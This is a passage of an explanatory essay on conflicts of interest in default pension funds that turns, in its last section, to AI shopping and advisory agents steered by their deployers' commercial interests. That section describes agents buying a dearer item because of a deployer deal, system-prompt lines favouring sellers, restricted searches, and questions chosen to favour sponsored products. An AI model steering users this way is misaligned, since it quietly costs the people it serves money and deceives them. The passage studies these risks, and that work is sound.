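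A default fund makes this even simpler, because it doesn't depend on workers making mistakes when they choose funds. If the default is expensive and the menu also includes a cheap fund, attentive workers can switch while the rest pay the higher fees. Bubb and Warren don't model this case, but the same reasoning applies.

### When the administrator sells its own funds

In the United States, the company that administers a plan is often also a fund company. Under this arrangement, called bundled administration, it helps the employer choose the plan's funds and offers some of its own. An employer may like dealing with only one firm, but the administrator is then helping to decide whether its own funds should be in the plan.

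*It Pays to Set the Menu* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2015) examines whether administrators favour their own funds. It tracks which funds were added to and removed from the investment menus of 2,494 American plans, run by 1,826 firms between 1998 and 2009. Most plans offered both affiliated funds, which belong to the administrator, and unaffiliated funds from other companies.

Among funds whose returns over the previous three years ranked in the worst tenth, plans removed 25.5% of the unaffiliated funds each year, but only 13.7% of the affiliated ones. Among the best tenth, the two rates were almost the same. Administrators removed their own worst funds even less often than their own slightly better ones.

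Pool and colleagues looked at funds that were affiliated with the administrator in one plan but not in another in the same year. The pattern was similar, so it doesn't come from differences between the funds that might justify keeping an administrator's own.

When a plan removed an affiliated fund, it added another of the administrator's funds that year 95.7% of the time. When it removed an unaffiliated fund, it added another from the same company only 43.2% of the time. Good returns also mattered less for an administrator's own funds. Among unaffiliated funds, those in the top tenth by returns were about nine times as likely to be added to a menu as those in the bottom tenth, compared with only three times among affiliated funds.

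Administrators had good reason to protect their weakest funds, because other investors were withdrawing money and pension savers, who tend to stay put, could replace some of it. Savers did little to correct this bias toward weak funds. Most of the money that left poor funds did so because the employer or administrator removed those funds from the plan, not because savers moved it.

Savers didn't benefit when administrators kept their own bad funds on the menu, as they would have if the administrators had rightly expected a recovery. Pool and colleagues studied affiliated American share funds that had performed in the worst tenth but stayed on the menu. Over the following year, these funds trailed by 0.33% a month, or about 3.96% a year, after adjusting for risk and investment style. Poor unaffiliated funds that plans had kept did about 3 percentage points a year better. The shortfall is less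 clear under a simpler adjustment for risk, but the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated funds is about the same.

Pool and colleagues also found some advantages to affiliated funds, which were cheaper on average and more likely to be index funds (13%, compared with 6% of unaffiliated funds). Before 2007, administrators protected their own funds regardless of performance, but from 2007 to 2009 they protected only those that performed badly.

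Pool and colleagues studied whole menus and couldn't see which fund each plan used as its default. Their results hold when they leave out target-date funds. An administrator that is lenient toward its own funds may well be so when it helps choose the default, which even fewer savers would leave. But the study doesn't test this, and employers might watch the default more closely than the rest of the menu because so many of their workers are in it.

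### Payments from other companies' funds

An administrator can also make money from funds it doesn't run. Under revenue sharing, a fund passes part of its fee to the plan's administrator. In principle, this pays for work such as keeping savers' records, which the fund would otherwise do itself.

Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, in *Mutual Fund Revenue Sharing in 401(k) Plans*, describe the 2012 fund menu of the plan at Protective Life, an American insurer. One fund, Neuberger Berman Genesis, charged 1.12% a year and passed 0.40% to the plan's administrator. A saver with $10,000 in this fund paid $112 a year, of which $40 went to the administrator. The plan had about $15.6 million in the fund, so the administrator received roughly $63,000 a year from it. A Vanguard bond fund on the same menu paid the administrator nothing.

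In the main 2022 version of the paper, the same researchers studied the 1,000 largest American plans from 2009 to 2013. In 54% of the plans, at least one outside fund shared its revenue with the administrator. These funds paid an average of 0.18% of assets a year. Each year, plans with revenue sharing removed about 20% of the funds that paid and 28% of those that didn't. They were also more likely to add funds that paid administrators elsewhere. In plans without revenue sharing, a fund's record of paying made no difference to its chances of being added.

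Pool and colleagues found that savers paid more in total in plans with revenue sharing. An administrator that gets $40 from a fund could charge the saver $40 less to offset it, but direct charges in these plans were no lower, and the funds were more expensive. The funds that paid administrators also had weaker returns, mostly because of their higher fees. US government auditors had already warned in 2011 that some administrators might be charging twice for the same service.

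Reuter (2021), in *Discussion of "Mutual Fund Revenue Sharing in 401(k) Plans"*, questions whether this shows a conflict of interest. No law obliges an employer to pay for running its plan, and some may choose revenue sharing because they want savers to pay. Savers would then face higher fees even if the administrator were honest. Reuter also points out that some administrators refund part of the money, and that the data may not include these refunds. Pool and colleagues respond that the reported payments should already exclude refunds, and that fewer than 5% of plans passed refunds on to savers in those years.

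Researchers still disagree about why fees differ so much between plans. Reuter's 2024 review compares two studies. Loseto found that employers were only half as sensitive to fund fees as investors are, and blamed the differences on high profit margins. Yang attributed only about a quarter of the differences to profit margins, and the rest to services that only some plans provide.

Bhattacharya and Illanes, also in Reuter's review, found that small employers were especially keen to have savers cover plan costs through fund fees. Many could afford only a low-quality plan. If the government banned such plans, some of their workers would get a better plan and others would get none.

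Revenue sharing was already becoming less common during the study, and according to Reuter, the average payment by funds that shared revenue fell from about 0.21% to 0.15% of assets between 2009 and 2013. The research doesn't show how much of the shared revenue came from default funds, which Reuter lists as worth finding out.

### Conflicts inside target-date funds

A target-date fund usually holds other funds, and the company that runs it chooses them. The company can fill the target-date fund with its own products, including some that would attract little money on their own. Savers in the default then own these products without having seen them on the plan's investment menu.

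Sandhya (2011), in *Agency Problems in Target-Date Funds*, compared target-date funds with balanced funds, which hold both shares and bonds but don't shift between them as the saver ages. American plans may use either as a default. The target-date funds did worse because some of them held expensive, poorly performing funds run by the same company. In a 2012 dissertation based on the same research, Sandhya adds that balanced funds attracted more money when they did well, but returns had no visible effect on how much money flowed into target-date funds. A company that runs a target-date fund therefore has less to gain from improving it.

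Some fund companies took extra risks instead. Balduzzi and Reuter, whose work Reuter's review summarises, studied target-date funds from 1994 to 2012. Companies that entered the market after the 2006 law made riskier bets of their own, beyond ordinary market risk. Balduzzi and Reuter think these companies were trying to attract customers. A very good year gets a new fund noticed, and a bad year does the company little harm because the fund holds little money, but savers bear the risk in both cases. The researchers also found very few signs that employers were choosing funds to suit their workers, with safer funds at riskier firms.

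David Brown and Shaun Davies estimate that target-date funds overcharged investors by $30 billion between 2008 and 2019 (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). $1 million invested in one of the largest target-date funds in 2006 would have grown to about $2.2 million by 2021, while a similar portfolio that the investor put together themselves would have reached nearly $2.5 million.

Brown and Davies built these alternative portfolios from cheap Vanguard funds whose returns moved in step with each target-date fund. LeCompte reports in *Overcharging for Target-Date Funds* that the copies outperformed the originals by 1.28 percentage points a year. About two thirds of the difference came from lower fees, and the rest from holding less cash. The method gives a good idea of what the investments themselves should cost, but it makes pension funds look worse than they are if their fees also help pay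 for running the plan. Savers also can't always buy the cheap version, because a workplace plan offers only the funds on its menu.

A study by Massa, Moussawi and Simonov found that target-date funds performed worse the further they were from their target date. PLANSPONSOR reports a shortfall of 0.029 percentage points for each additional year to the target date. The researchers say this would reduce the fund's performance by 21% for someone who held it for 50 years. They argue that managers take advantage of young savers, who are the least attentive.

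Other researchers have criticized this study. In ThinkAdvisor's *Retirement Scholars Rip Study Finding Target Date Funds 'Exploit' Investors* (2021), Blanchett disputes the study's claim that savers pay one fee for the target-date fund and another for the funds inside it, saying that hardly any of the largest providers charge the extra fee. Simonov replies that many funds do, and that a company can also raise costs by filling its target-date fund with more expensive versions of its own funds. The disagreement matters because a few very large companies hold much of the money, so a bad practice at many small funds might affect relatively few savers.

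### The Australian Royal Commission

Australia's Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry held public hearings in 2018 that examined conflicts of interest in the pension industry, which Australians call superannuation. The commissioner, the former judge Kenneth Hayne, published the final report in February 2019. Much of the pension evidence concerned retail funds, which companies run for profit. At the time, many of them belonged to the big banks or to AMP, a financial company. A retail fund's trustee had a legal duty to the fund's members, but it often belonged to the same corporate group as the firms it paid for administration and investment.

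Some of the clearest evidence about defaults came from the move to MySuper. Trustees had until July 2017 to transfer older default savings into one of these standard products. The law banned adviser commissions in MySuper, while many older products still paid them. An early transfer could therefore save members money but reduce the income of the company's advisers. The Commission heard that some trustees delayed the transfers. Colonial First State, then owned by Commonwealth Bank, admitted that it had put thousands of members' new contributions into an older product when the law required MySuper.

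The Commission also looked at how funds win over employers. Hostplus, a not-for-profit fund, had taken employers to the tennis. Hayne recommended banning this kind of hospitality where its purpose is to get an employer to pick a fund as its default, and said trustees should have no business other than looking after the fund. The Hostplus case suggests that removing the profit motive isn't enough to prevent this kind of hospitality, because the people running a not-for-profit fund also want it to grow. The Commission chose its cases to examine possible misconduct, so they don't show how common these practices were.

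### What savers would do on their own

Many default funds are now cheap. The average fee of American target-date funds roughly halved between 2008 and 2022, according to the Investment Company Institute. Vanguard's target-date funds hold index funds, which leaves little room for an expensive manager. Much of the research on conflicts of interest uses data from before 2014, so it probably overstates what a typical American saver loses today.

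Target-date funds may not be unusually bad, either. Retirement Income Journal's *Target Date Funds* describes a study from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, which found that target-date funds fell short of their benchmarks but did about as well as other mutual funds. Savers who left the default for another fund in their plan might therefore gain nothing.

Savers might even lose by choosing their own funds. Reuter's review covers a study by Tang and colleagues of Vanguard plans, about 94% of which offered a good enough choice of funds. Most savers still chose poor portfolios, which could cost them as much as a fifth of their retirement wealth over 35 years. In one large plan in the 1990s, nearly half of the savers held no shares. In the 20 largest American defined-contribution plans in 2001, 44% of the money was in the employer's own shares, so a worker whose company failed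 could lose a job and much of a pension at once.

Savers have tended to do better when someone moved them into a target-date fund. Keim and Mitchell studied a large non-profit employer that dropped 39 funds from its menu in 2012. About three quarters of the savers affected didn't choose a replacement, so the plan moved their money into a target-date fund for their age, which lowered their fees and risk. Chalmers and Reuter studied a plan that replaced brokers with target-date funds for new members. Among people who would have wanted a broker's advice, those with target-date funds got better results than those who followed a broker's recommendations.

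A default can thus be much better than what savers would choose and still be much worse than it should be. Suppose someone saves $2,000 at the end of each year for 40 years. If they choose their own funds, they earn 4% a year after fees and mistakes and end up with about $190,000. An expensive default earns them 4.5% and about $214,000. A cheap default with the same investments earns them 5% and about $242,000. The provider of the expensive default can truthfully say that it made the saver $24,000 better off, and the saver may never find out that the cheap one would have added another $28,000.

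## What a default fund is told to aim for

A default fund can fail savers even when everyone behind it is honest, because it is hard to turn what savers want into an instruction for the fund manager. Savers want enough to live on for as long as they live. How much they need depends on future prices, how long they live, when they stop work and what other income they have. Nobody knows these things when a 25-year-old makes a first contribution.

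Employers and trustees give the fund manager a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. A user who tells an AI agent to find the cheapest home insurance does much the same. The price is easy to check, but the user may not learn for years whether the policy covers a flood.

### The targets that managers get

One common proxy for safety is low volatility, meaning the fund's value changes little from month to month. But retired people depend on what their savings can buy, and a steady balance can buy very little. Suppose a worker saves $3,000 a year for 40 years, with the contribution rising with inflation. In a cash-like fund that earns 1% a year above inflation, the account ends at about $147,000 in today's money. In a mix of shares and bonds that earns 4% above inflation, it ends at about $285,000. The mix might earn less than that, but the cash-like fund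 is almost certain to leave the worker with a disappointing amount.

Many American employers used to choose a cash-like fund as the default. *Life-Cycle Patterns in the Design and Adoption of Default Funds* (Inkmann and Shi, 2014) cites a study of American companies with automatic enrolment in 2001, which found that 66% used a money market fund or a stable value fund, both of which aim to avoid any fall in the balance. This was sensible for employers, because workers were more likely to sue over a loss than over slow growth. Cash-like defaults became much rarer after the 2006 pension law, which protected employers that used one of a few approved kinds of default. Australian employers had taken more risk all along. By one estimate the paper cites, the average default there held 67% in shares in 2008.

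Low cost is a better proxy, because a fee always reduces what the saver gets. It works well for comparing two funds that hold the same investments but badly for deciding what to hold, since a cash fund can cost less than a global share fund. If employers choose providers mainly on price, every provider has a reason to avoid investments that cost more to manage, including any that would be worth the money.

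Trustees can also compare a fund with its competitors. This exposes a manager who does the same job worse than others, but it can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Suppose most funds hold 50% in shares and one manager holds 80%, believing this is better for young savers. In a year when shares fall 30% and bonds stay level, most funds lose 15% and this one loses 24%. The manager may well lose the contract before the extra shares have time to pay off. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of behaviour when only part of a job is easy to measure.

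Target-date funds add another proxy, the year of retirement. The provider often estimates it from the saver's date of birth. Someone who loses a job at 58, or carries on working until 70, then has the wrong mix of investments for several years. The manager also can't tell from the date what the saver will do with the money.

### Why young savers should hold more shares

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of their wealth an investor should put into shares. Under some simplifying assumptions, the answer is

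share = (μ − r)/(γσ²)

Here μ is the expected yearly return on shares, r is the return on a safe investment, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The volatility of shares, σ, is the standard deviation of their yearly return. Suppose shares are expected to return 4 percentage points more than the safe investment and σ is 20%, so σ² is 0.04. An investor with a γ of 2 should hold 50% in shares, and a more cautious one with a γ of 4 should hold 25%.

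Age doesn't appear in the formula. In Merton's model, having time to wait out a crash doesn't by itself justify the common view that young people can take more risk, because shares could also fall further in that time.

The case for holding more shares when young comes from future wages. For most people, wages are fairly steady, so they resemble a bond more than a share. A young worker therefore already owns something like a very large bond. If *W* is the worker's savings and *H* is the value today of their future wages, the formula applies to the total, but the shares all have to fit inside the savings:

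share of savings = (μ − r)/(γσ²) × (W + H)/W

The table applies this to a worker who earns £30,000 a year until 65. It discounts future wages at 2% above inflation and caps the allocation to shares at 100% because few pension funds borrow to invest.

| Age | Savings | Value of future wages | Savings in shares (γ = 2) | Savings in shares (γ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £20,000 | £750,000 | 100% | 100% |
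| 55 | £200,000 | £269,000 | 100% | 59% |
| 60 | £250,000 | £141,000 | 78% | 39% |
| 65 | £300,000 | £0 | 50% | 25% |

Without the cap, even the cautious 30-year-old would hold over nine times their savings in shares. By 60, the right proportion to hold in shares depends heavily on γ, which no provider can look up. It also depends on the saver's job. If a fifth of the 60-year-old's future wages rose and fell with the stock market, the 78% would drop to 67%. A state pension raises that proportion, because it provides steady income after the wages stop.

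Dahlquist, Setty and Vestman (2014), in *On the Design of a Default Pension Fund*, built a much more detailed model of this kind for Sweden. They found that cutting the default fund's allocation to shares from 100% to 50% would reduce default savers' spending by about 3% in every year of retirement. Borrowing to raise the allocation to 150%, which the Swedish default has been allowed to do since 2010, would increase their spending by about 4%.

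Sweden is unusual, though, because its savers have a large, steady pension to fall back on. Only 2.5% of earnings goes into the individual investment account, while 16% goes into a separate state account that grows in line with wages. The gains are also averages over many possible futures. If shares fell 30%, a fund with 150% in shares would lose about 45%.

### One fund for unlike savers

Before target-date funds became common, most default funds held a single mix of assets for savers of every age. Inkmann and Shi tested whether Australian trustees at least chose a mix that suited their typical member. They used the regulator's records of pension plans from 2004 to 2012, before the MySuper rules took effect.

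The trustees did roughly what the theory recommends. After allowing for other differences, Inkmann and Shi found that default funds with an average member age of 30 held about 77% in risky assets, while those with an average age of 65 held about 23%. They found no such pattern in defined-benefit plans, where the theory doesn't predict one.

But a mix that suits the average member may suit few of the others. In the DC plans they studied, the average age was 44, with a standard deviation of 14 years. If the risky share falls with age in a straight line between the two figures above, a typical plan would hold about 55% in risky assets. By the trustees' standard, its 30-year-olds should have 77% and its 58-year-olds about 34%.

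In plans whose members were close in age, the default held about 67% of the money, compared with about 22% in plans with a wide spread of ages. Members may have noticed how well the default suited their age, though studies of inertia would lead one to expect much less attention from them. The gap may instead reflect other differences between the plans, such as how they sell their products. Inkmann and Shi acknowledge that some retail plans deliberately chose a default of pure cash to encourage customers to seek investment advice, which left those who didn't seek it in cash.

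A target-date fund adjusts its investments to the saver's age, but two people of 60 can still need very different investments. Dahlquist and colleagues matched the Swedish pension accounts of 337,032 people with their other savings. Those who had always been in the default were poorer and less educated than those who chose funds. They were also 9 percentage points less likely to own shares outside the pension system, after allowing for differences such as wealth and education.

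A cautious default therefore does the most harm to people who depend on it. In the Swedish model, if the government put everybody into one fund with too few shares, active investors could make up for it by buying shares with their other savings, but most default savers couldn't. To do better, a provider would need to know about each saver's house, spouse, health and other accounts, and it usually knows none of these. An AI agent with access to a user's finances could find out much more, which is an advantage over a default fund.

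### The British bond losses of 2022

Until April 2015, British tax rules pushed most people with a DC pension to spend the bulk of it on an annuity, which pays an income for life. Many default funds prepared for this by moving savers' money into long-term bonds over the five or ten years before retirement. They often kept a quarter in cash, because savers could take that much as a tax-free lump sum.

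Some default funds aimed to keep a saver's future income steady, even if the account balance moved around. They held bonds, which insurers also use to back annuities. When bond prices fall, the account shrinks, but annuities get cheaper too, so the saver can still buy about the same income.

In 2015 the British government let savers take their pension savings however they liked, and most of them stopped buying annuities. Many providers redesigned their defaults, but some savers, particularly in older plans, stayed in defaults designed for people who would buy an annuity. In 2022 interest rates rose sharply, and British government bonds with more than 15 years to run lost about 40% of their value.

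A saver close to retirement might have £75,000 in these bonds and £25,000 in cash. If the bonds fall by 40%, the £100,000 becomes £70,000. If annuity rates also rise from 5% to 7%, roughly as they did in Britain that year, the bond money buys an income of £3,150 a year instead of £3,750. So even someone who wanted an annuity loses 16% of that income, because the bonds in the fund had longer to run than those that determine annuity prices. Someone who planned to draw the money out gradually loses 30% of it, although higher interest rates will help to earn some of it back.

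The managers followed an instruction that had been right for most savers when it was written but no longer was. None of this required a hidden fee or a biased choice of funds. A standing instruction to an AI agent can also go out of date, especially if the user has stopped reading the agent's reports.

### Britain's power to require private assets

Default funds now hold so much money that governments have become interested in what they buy. In Britain, the *Pension Schemes Act 2026* lets ministers require the largest kinds of workplace pension to put a minimum share of their main default funds into private assets, such as stakes in unlisted companies, private loans, land and infrastructure. Ministers could set the minimum as high as 10%, and require up to 5% to be linked to the British economy. Employers could no longer automatically enrol workers in a plan that fell short. The requirement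 would override any conflicting rules in a plan.

The power has unusually tight limits, most of which the House of Lords got the government to accept over several weeks of argument. According to Burness Paull's *Pension Schemes Bill receives Royal Assent* (2026), a summary by a Scottish law firm, ministers can't use the power before 2028, can use it only once, and lose it at the end of 2032 if they haven't used it. Stapleton, in *Parliament agrees Pension Schemes Bill paving way for Royal Assent*, adds that the power expires in 2035 even if they have used it.

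A plan can also ask for an exemption if it concludes that complying is "likely not to be in the best interests of members". The regulator must grant the exemption if that conclusion is reasonable. An earlier version would have required the plan to show that its members were likely to suffer material financial harm.

The government's case is that the market relies too heavily on cost as a proxy. Torsten Bell, the pensions minister, told the House of Commons that this "excessively narrow focus on costs" was the biggest barrier to a better spread of investments, according to Burness Paull. Private assets cost more to manage, so a provider that adds them has to charge more or earn less, and may lose employers to a cheaper rival. If every provider has to hold some, none loses business by doing so. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because savers gain only if private assets earn enough to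 cover the extra cost. Under the Act, ministers can intervene only after regulators have assessed whether competition really holds providers back.

Fidelity's *Pension Schemes Bill finalised by Parliament* describes opponents' worries about political influence on investments and interference with trustees' duties. The British requirement is the hardest part to defend on savers' behalf. A wider choice of investments may help them, but a rule in favour of one country narrows that choice again. British workers also depend on the British economy for their wages, which by the life-cycle argument is a reason to invest more of their savings elsewhere. The second goal is explicit in the Act, which requires ministers to publish a report on how using the power would affect both savers and economic growth before they use it.

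For now, the government is relying on a voluntary promise. Under the Mansion House Accord, 17 pension providers agreed to invest more in private assets, including British ones, by 2030, and the caps in the Act match the Accord's targets. In July 2026, master trusts, which are pension plans that serve many employers, held £5.3 billion in unlisted British assets, in a market of about £200 billion (Professional Pensions, *TPR data shows 25 master trusts have invested £5.3bn*, 2026). That is under 3%, against a British target of 5%. In October, Bell asked for faster progress and called 2030 "practically tomorrow" (Stapleton, *Pensions minister calls for 'acceleration of progress' on UK growth investment*, 2026).

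The power could therefore change what default funds hold even if no minister uses it. Providers that buy private assets now to avoid a requirement later are already working towards the government's goal. Trustees still owe savers their usual duties, but the Act's exemption, advance report and review of the effects apply only to a formal requirement.

### Private assets in American defaults

The American government, by contrast, is making private assets legally safer for employers to choose. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order on alternative assets, including private equity, private loans and cryptocurrency, in 401(k) plans. It directed the Labor Department to clarify employers' duties and curb the lawsuits that discouraged such investments. The department published a draft rule in March 2026 and the final version on 8 December.

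*DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* (Almazora, 2026) describes a US Department of Labor rule that covers default funds and is optional for employers. Under the rule, an employer choosing a fund considers its performance, fees, liquidity (how easily the fund can sell its assets), valuation, benchmark and complexity. If the employer then makes a reasonable judgment and acts on it, it has met its legal duty of prudence, and its judgment "shall be entitled to deference". After critics called the draft a box-ticking exercise, the department restored a requirement that the choice follow from the analysis, and dropped a line that would have presumed such employers to be prudent. The rule takes effect 65 days after official publication, which should be in mid-February 2027.

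Most savers would hold these assets through the default fund. The Rupture Brief's *Labor Department Shields 401(k) Sponsors That Add Private Equity and Crypto* (2026), drawing on reporting by CNBC, says officials expect them to be included in target-date funds. Several managers are considering a share of 5% to 15%, which would add roughly 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points to the fund's yearly cost. At either end of that range, the private assets would have to return about one percentage point a year more than the assets they replaced to cover the added cost. If a 15% share returned no more than what it replaced, a worker who saved $3,000 a year for 40 years would end up with about $13,000 less than the $362,000 they would otherwise have had at a 5% annual return.

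Supporters expect private assets to do better than that. The Investment Company Institute, whose members sell funds, points to its own 40-year simulation, in which target-date funds with 20% in private assets produced a "materially higher" median balance than funds with only public investments. The labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, argues that ordinary savers should be able to buy what large pension plans and wealthy people already can. These are fair points, but a median gives little information about savers who do badly, and the simulation's results depend on the returns it assumes. Large pension plans can also negotiate fees and pick managers in ways that a small employer can't.

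Opponents argued that the rule would weaken legal protection and move savings into assets that are harder to value. They also said that lawsuits had pushed fees down, and that deference to employers could let fees rise again. Bloomberg News reported that nearly 12,000 of the supportive comments in the public consultation may have been fabricated, and three members of Congress asked federal investigators to look into it. The department says it reviewed more than 47,000 comments in all.

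Valuation can also make private assets look less risky than they are. They have no daily market price, so managers estimate their value, and the estimates tend to move less than a market price would. In the earlier example, Merton's formula put half of the investor's wealth in shares with a volatility of 20%. If the same shares had appeared to have a volatility of 10%, the formula would have recommended 200%. A manager with a low-volatility target can therefore meet it by buying assets that are rarely priced, without making the saver's retirement income any safer.

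The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds DOL Final Rule on Retirement Plan Investments* (2026) calls the new rule "asset-neutral", and on its face it is, since it applies the same factors to any fund. But Almazora's *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier, the Department of Labor had proposed a rule that officials expect will make environmental and social funds a rare choice in workplace plans. The department had also warned against cryptocurrency in 2022 and withdrawn the warning in 2025.

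A worker who is 30 now will probably see nine more presidential elections before retiring, and any of them could change the government's goals for default funds. Employers that add private assets under this rule may find them hard to sell if a later administration removes the protection.

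## The commercial interests of companies that run AI agents

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses a shopping example to explain what it calls the agentic loyalty problem. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the second seller. The agent has obeyed the instruction, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

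Companies that run AI agents have much the same conflict of interest as pension administrators that keep their own poorly performing funds on a plan's investment menu. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have largely overlooked this conflict because they usually think only about the agent and the person who gives it a goal. The company that runs the agent can also influence it, and may do so for its own benefit.

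### How a deployer's revenue can affect an agent's choice

The simplest way for a company to steer an agent towards certain sellers is to add a line to the system prompt asking the model to favour them. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that deployers usually write and users don't normally see.

A deployer can also limit where the agent looks. Suppose five shops sell the same kettle for £30, £34, £36, £38 and £40, but only the three most expensive shops pay the deployer for access. The agent compares those three offers fairly and buys the kettle for £36, so the user pays 20% more than the cheapest shop charges.

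*Agentic AI and consumers*, a March 2026 paper from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, describes a hypothetical agent that manages a household's shopping, subscriptions and bills. The customer may not know that the agent searches only some of the market or that hidden incentives bias its recommendations. The CMA worries that agents could steer people to products that earn a business more but suit them less, and that personalisation could make this harder to notice. If everyone gets a different answer, people can't easily check theirs against other people's. The CMA was looking ahead and didn't measure how often any of this happens.

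An assistant can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that tends to ask about whatever the sponsored product does best. If a sponsored laptop is heavy but has a long battery life, for example, the assistant asks about battery life and never mentions weight. The user truthfully answers that battery life matters. A second program, which has no information about the sponsor, then recommends the laptop based on the evidence available to it. An auditor who checked only the recommendation would find nothing wrong. The test used simulated shoppers, so it can't show how much real people would lose.

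Deployers can also charge sellers a referral fee on each sale. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a checkout feature in ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee on completed purchases. It said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. If all sellers pay the same percentage, the deployer has little reason to prefer one seller over another. At 2%, it would earn $9 on the $450 item and $8.50 on the $425 one. But it would earn nothing if the agent told the user to repair the one they already had.

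### How the main assistants earn money

Amazon sells its own products, runs a marketplace for other sellers, sells advertising and offers a shopping agent. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon added the feature to Alexa for Shopping, which uses a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products.

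In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that Amazon benefits from keeping shoppers in its app and learning what they buy elsewhere, and could steer them towards its advertisers. Amazon doesn't tell users how its agent weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether profit margins and advertising affect the recommendations. The paper doesn't show that Amazon steers anyone, but without this information a shopper would find it difficult to tell whether it does.

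OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on 30 November. The $3 billion rate may not last, because it was measured just after a shopping peak. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so ads are still a small part of its business.

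ChatGPT shows ads on its free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one language model reads the conversation and picks candidate ads, while a separate system writes the answer. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), the ad system also tracks what a person wants over several messages and runs auctions among advertisers.

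In September OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). These agents may be persuasive. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomised trials, which found that AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. A user who has just been talking to ChatGPT may not fully register that the sponsored agent works for the seller, even if it is clearly labelled.

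Other companies have connected their assistants to advertising. Google announced in May 2025 that it would test ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to target ads in most countries. Advertisers can also target the agents themselves. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that provide tools to AI agents and deliver ads along with the tools.

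### How much weight a firm gives its client

A company that runs an AI agent and wants both satisfied users and extra revenue has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that firms write this decision down. In the paper's model, a client hires a wealth manager, who uses an AI system to recommend investments and services. The manager is both the client's agent and the AI's principal. The AI has no interests of its own and maximises whatever objective the manager gives it.

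Let *C* be an option's value to the client and *W* its value to the firm. The AI chooses the option with the highest score on

λC + (1 − λ)W

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The closer λ is to 1, the more the client's interests count.

To see how high λ must be to protect the client, let *R* be the gap between the firm's most and least profitable options. Let *δ* be the smallest loss the client could suffer by getting something other than the best option. Moving away from the client's best option lowers the client's part of the score by at least λδ, and raises the firm's part by at most (1 − λ)R. The client's best option is therefore certain to win when

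λδ > (1 − λ)R

which rearranges to

λ > R/(R + δ)

Kurz and colleagues derive this threshold. If R is 40 and δ is 10, it equals 40/50, or 0.8. The table shows three options that fit these numbers, with all values in pounds.

| Option | Value to client | Value to firm | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 73 | 82 | 91 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 78 | 82 | 86 |
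| C | 60 | 45 | 55.5 | 57 | 58.5 |

At a weight of 0.7 the AI picks B, so the client loses £10 and the firm gains £40. At 0.8 the two options tie, and at any higher weight the client gets A. A lower weight would be enough if the client's best option also earned the firm a reasonable amount.

Suppose the seller of the $450 item in Riedl and Desai's example pays a 5% commission, or $22.50, and the seller of the $425 item pays nothing. The user would lose $25 by getting the more expensive item, so the deployer would buy the cheaper one only if it gave the user's interests a weight above 22.5/47.5, or 0.47. A deployer that weighted the user and itself equally, at 0.5 each, would buy the cheaper item. But if that item cost $445, the user would lose only $5, the threshold would rise to 0.82, and the same deployer would choose the $450 item. Deployers are therefore most tempted to steer users when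 each user loses little, and users are also least likely to notice small losses.

When an agent compares thousands of similar offers, the best two may differ by only a few pence, so the firm would need a weight extremely close to 1 to guarantee that the client always gets the best one. A high weight still limits the client's loss on any one decision to at most (1 − λ)R/λ, which is about £2.11 when R is £40 and λ is 0.95. Over hundreds of purchases a year, these losses could still add up to a noticeable sum.

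A high weight can also be misleading because, as Kurz and colleagues point out, its effect depends on the units. If the firm measures the client's value in hundreds of pounds and its own in single pounds, a λ of 0.95 treats £1 for the firm as equal to about £5.26 for the client.

Before the AI applies the model's weights, it must discard any option that breaks the law or the client's mandate, and then any that leaves either party worse off than an agreed reference service. The second rule can hurt the client. If the firm in the table must earn at least £20, the AI must discard option A, and the client gets B even at a λ of 0.99.

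Kurz and colleagues simulated eight situations involving four invented clients. In six of them, the AI chose a higher tier of service than was best for the client. Clients gave up between €1,178 and €2,264 of value, and managers gained between €3,062 and €10,381. The researchers used real exchange rates and bond yields but made up the clients' preferences and the managers' costs, so the amounts only illustrate the method.

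Kurz and colleagues defend counting the firm's profit in the formula on the grounds that it will influence the service anyway, since a firm that gives itself no weight can still decide which options the AI considers. Writing the weight down at least gives a reviewer something to check. This is a good argument in the case of a wealth manager with an independent reviewer, but someone using a shopping agent sees only the recommendation and can't tell from it what weight the firm used.

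### Experiments with sponsored products

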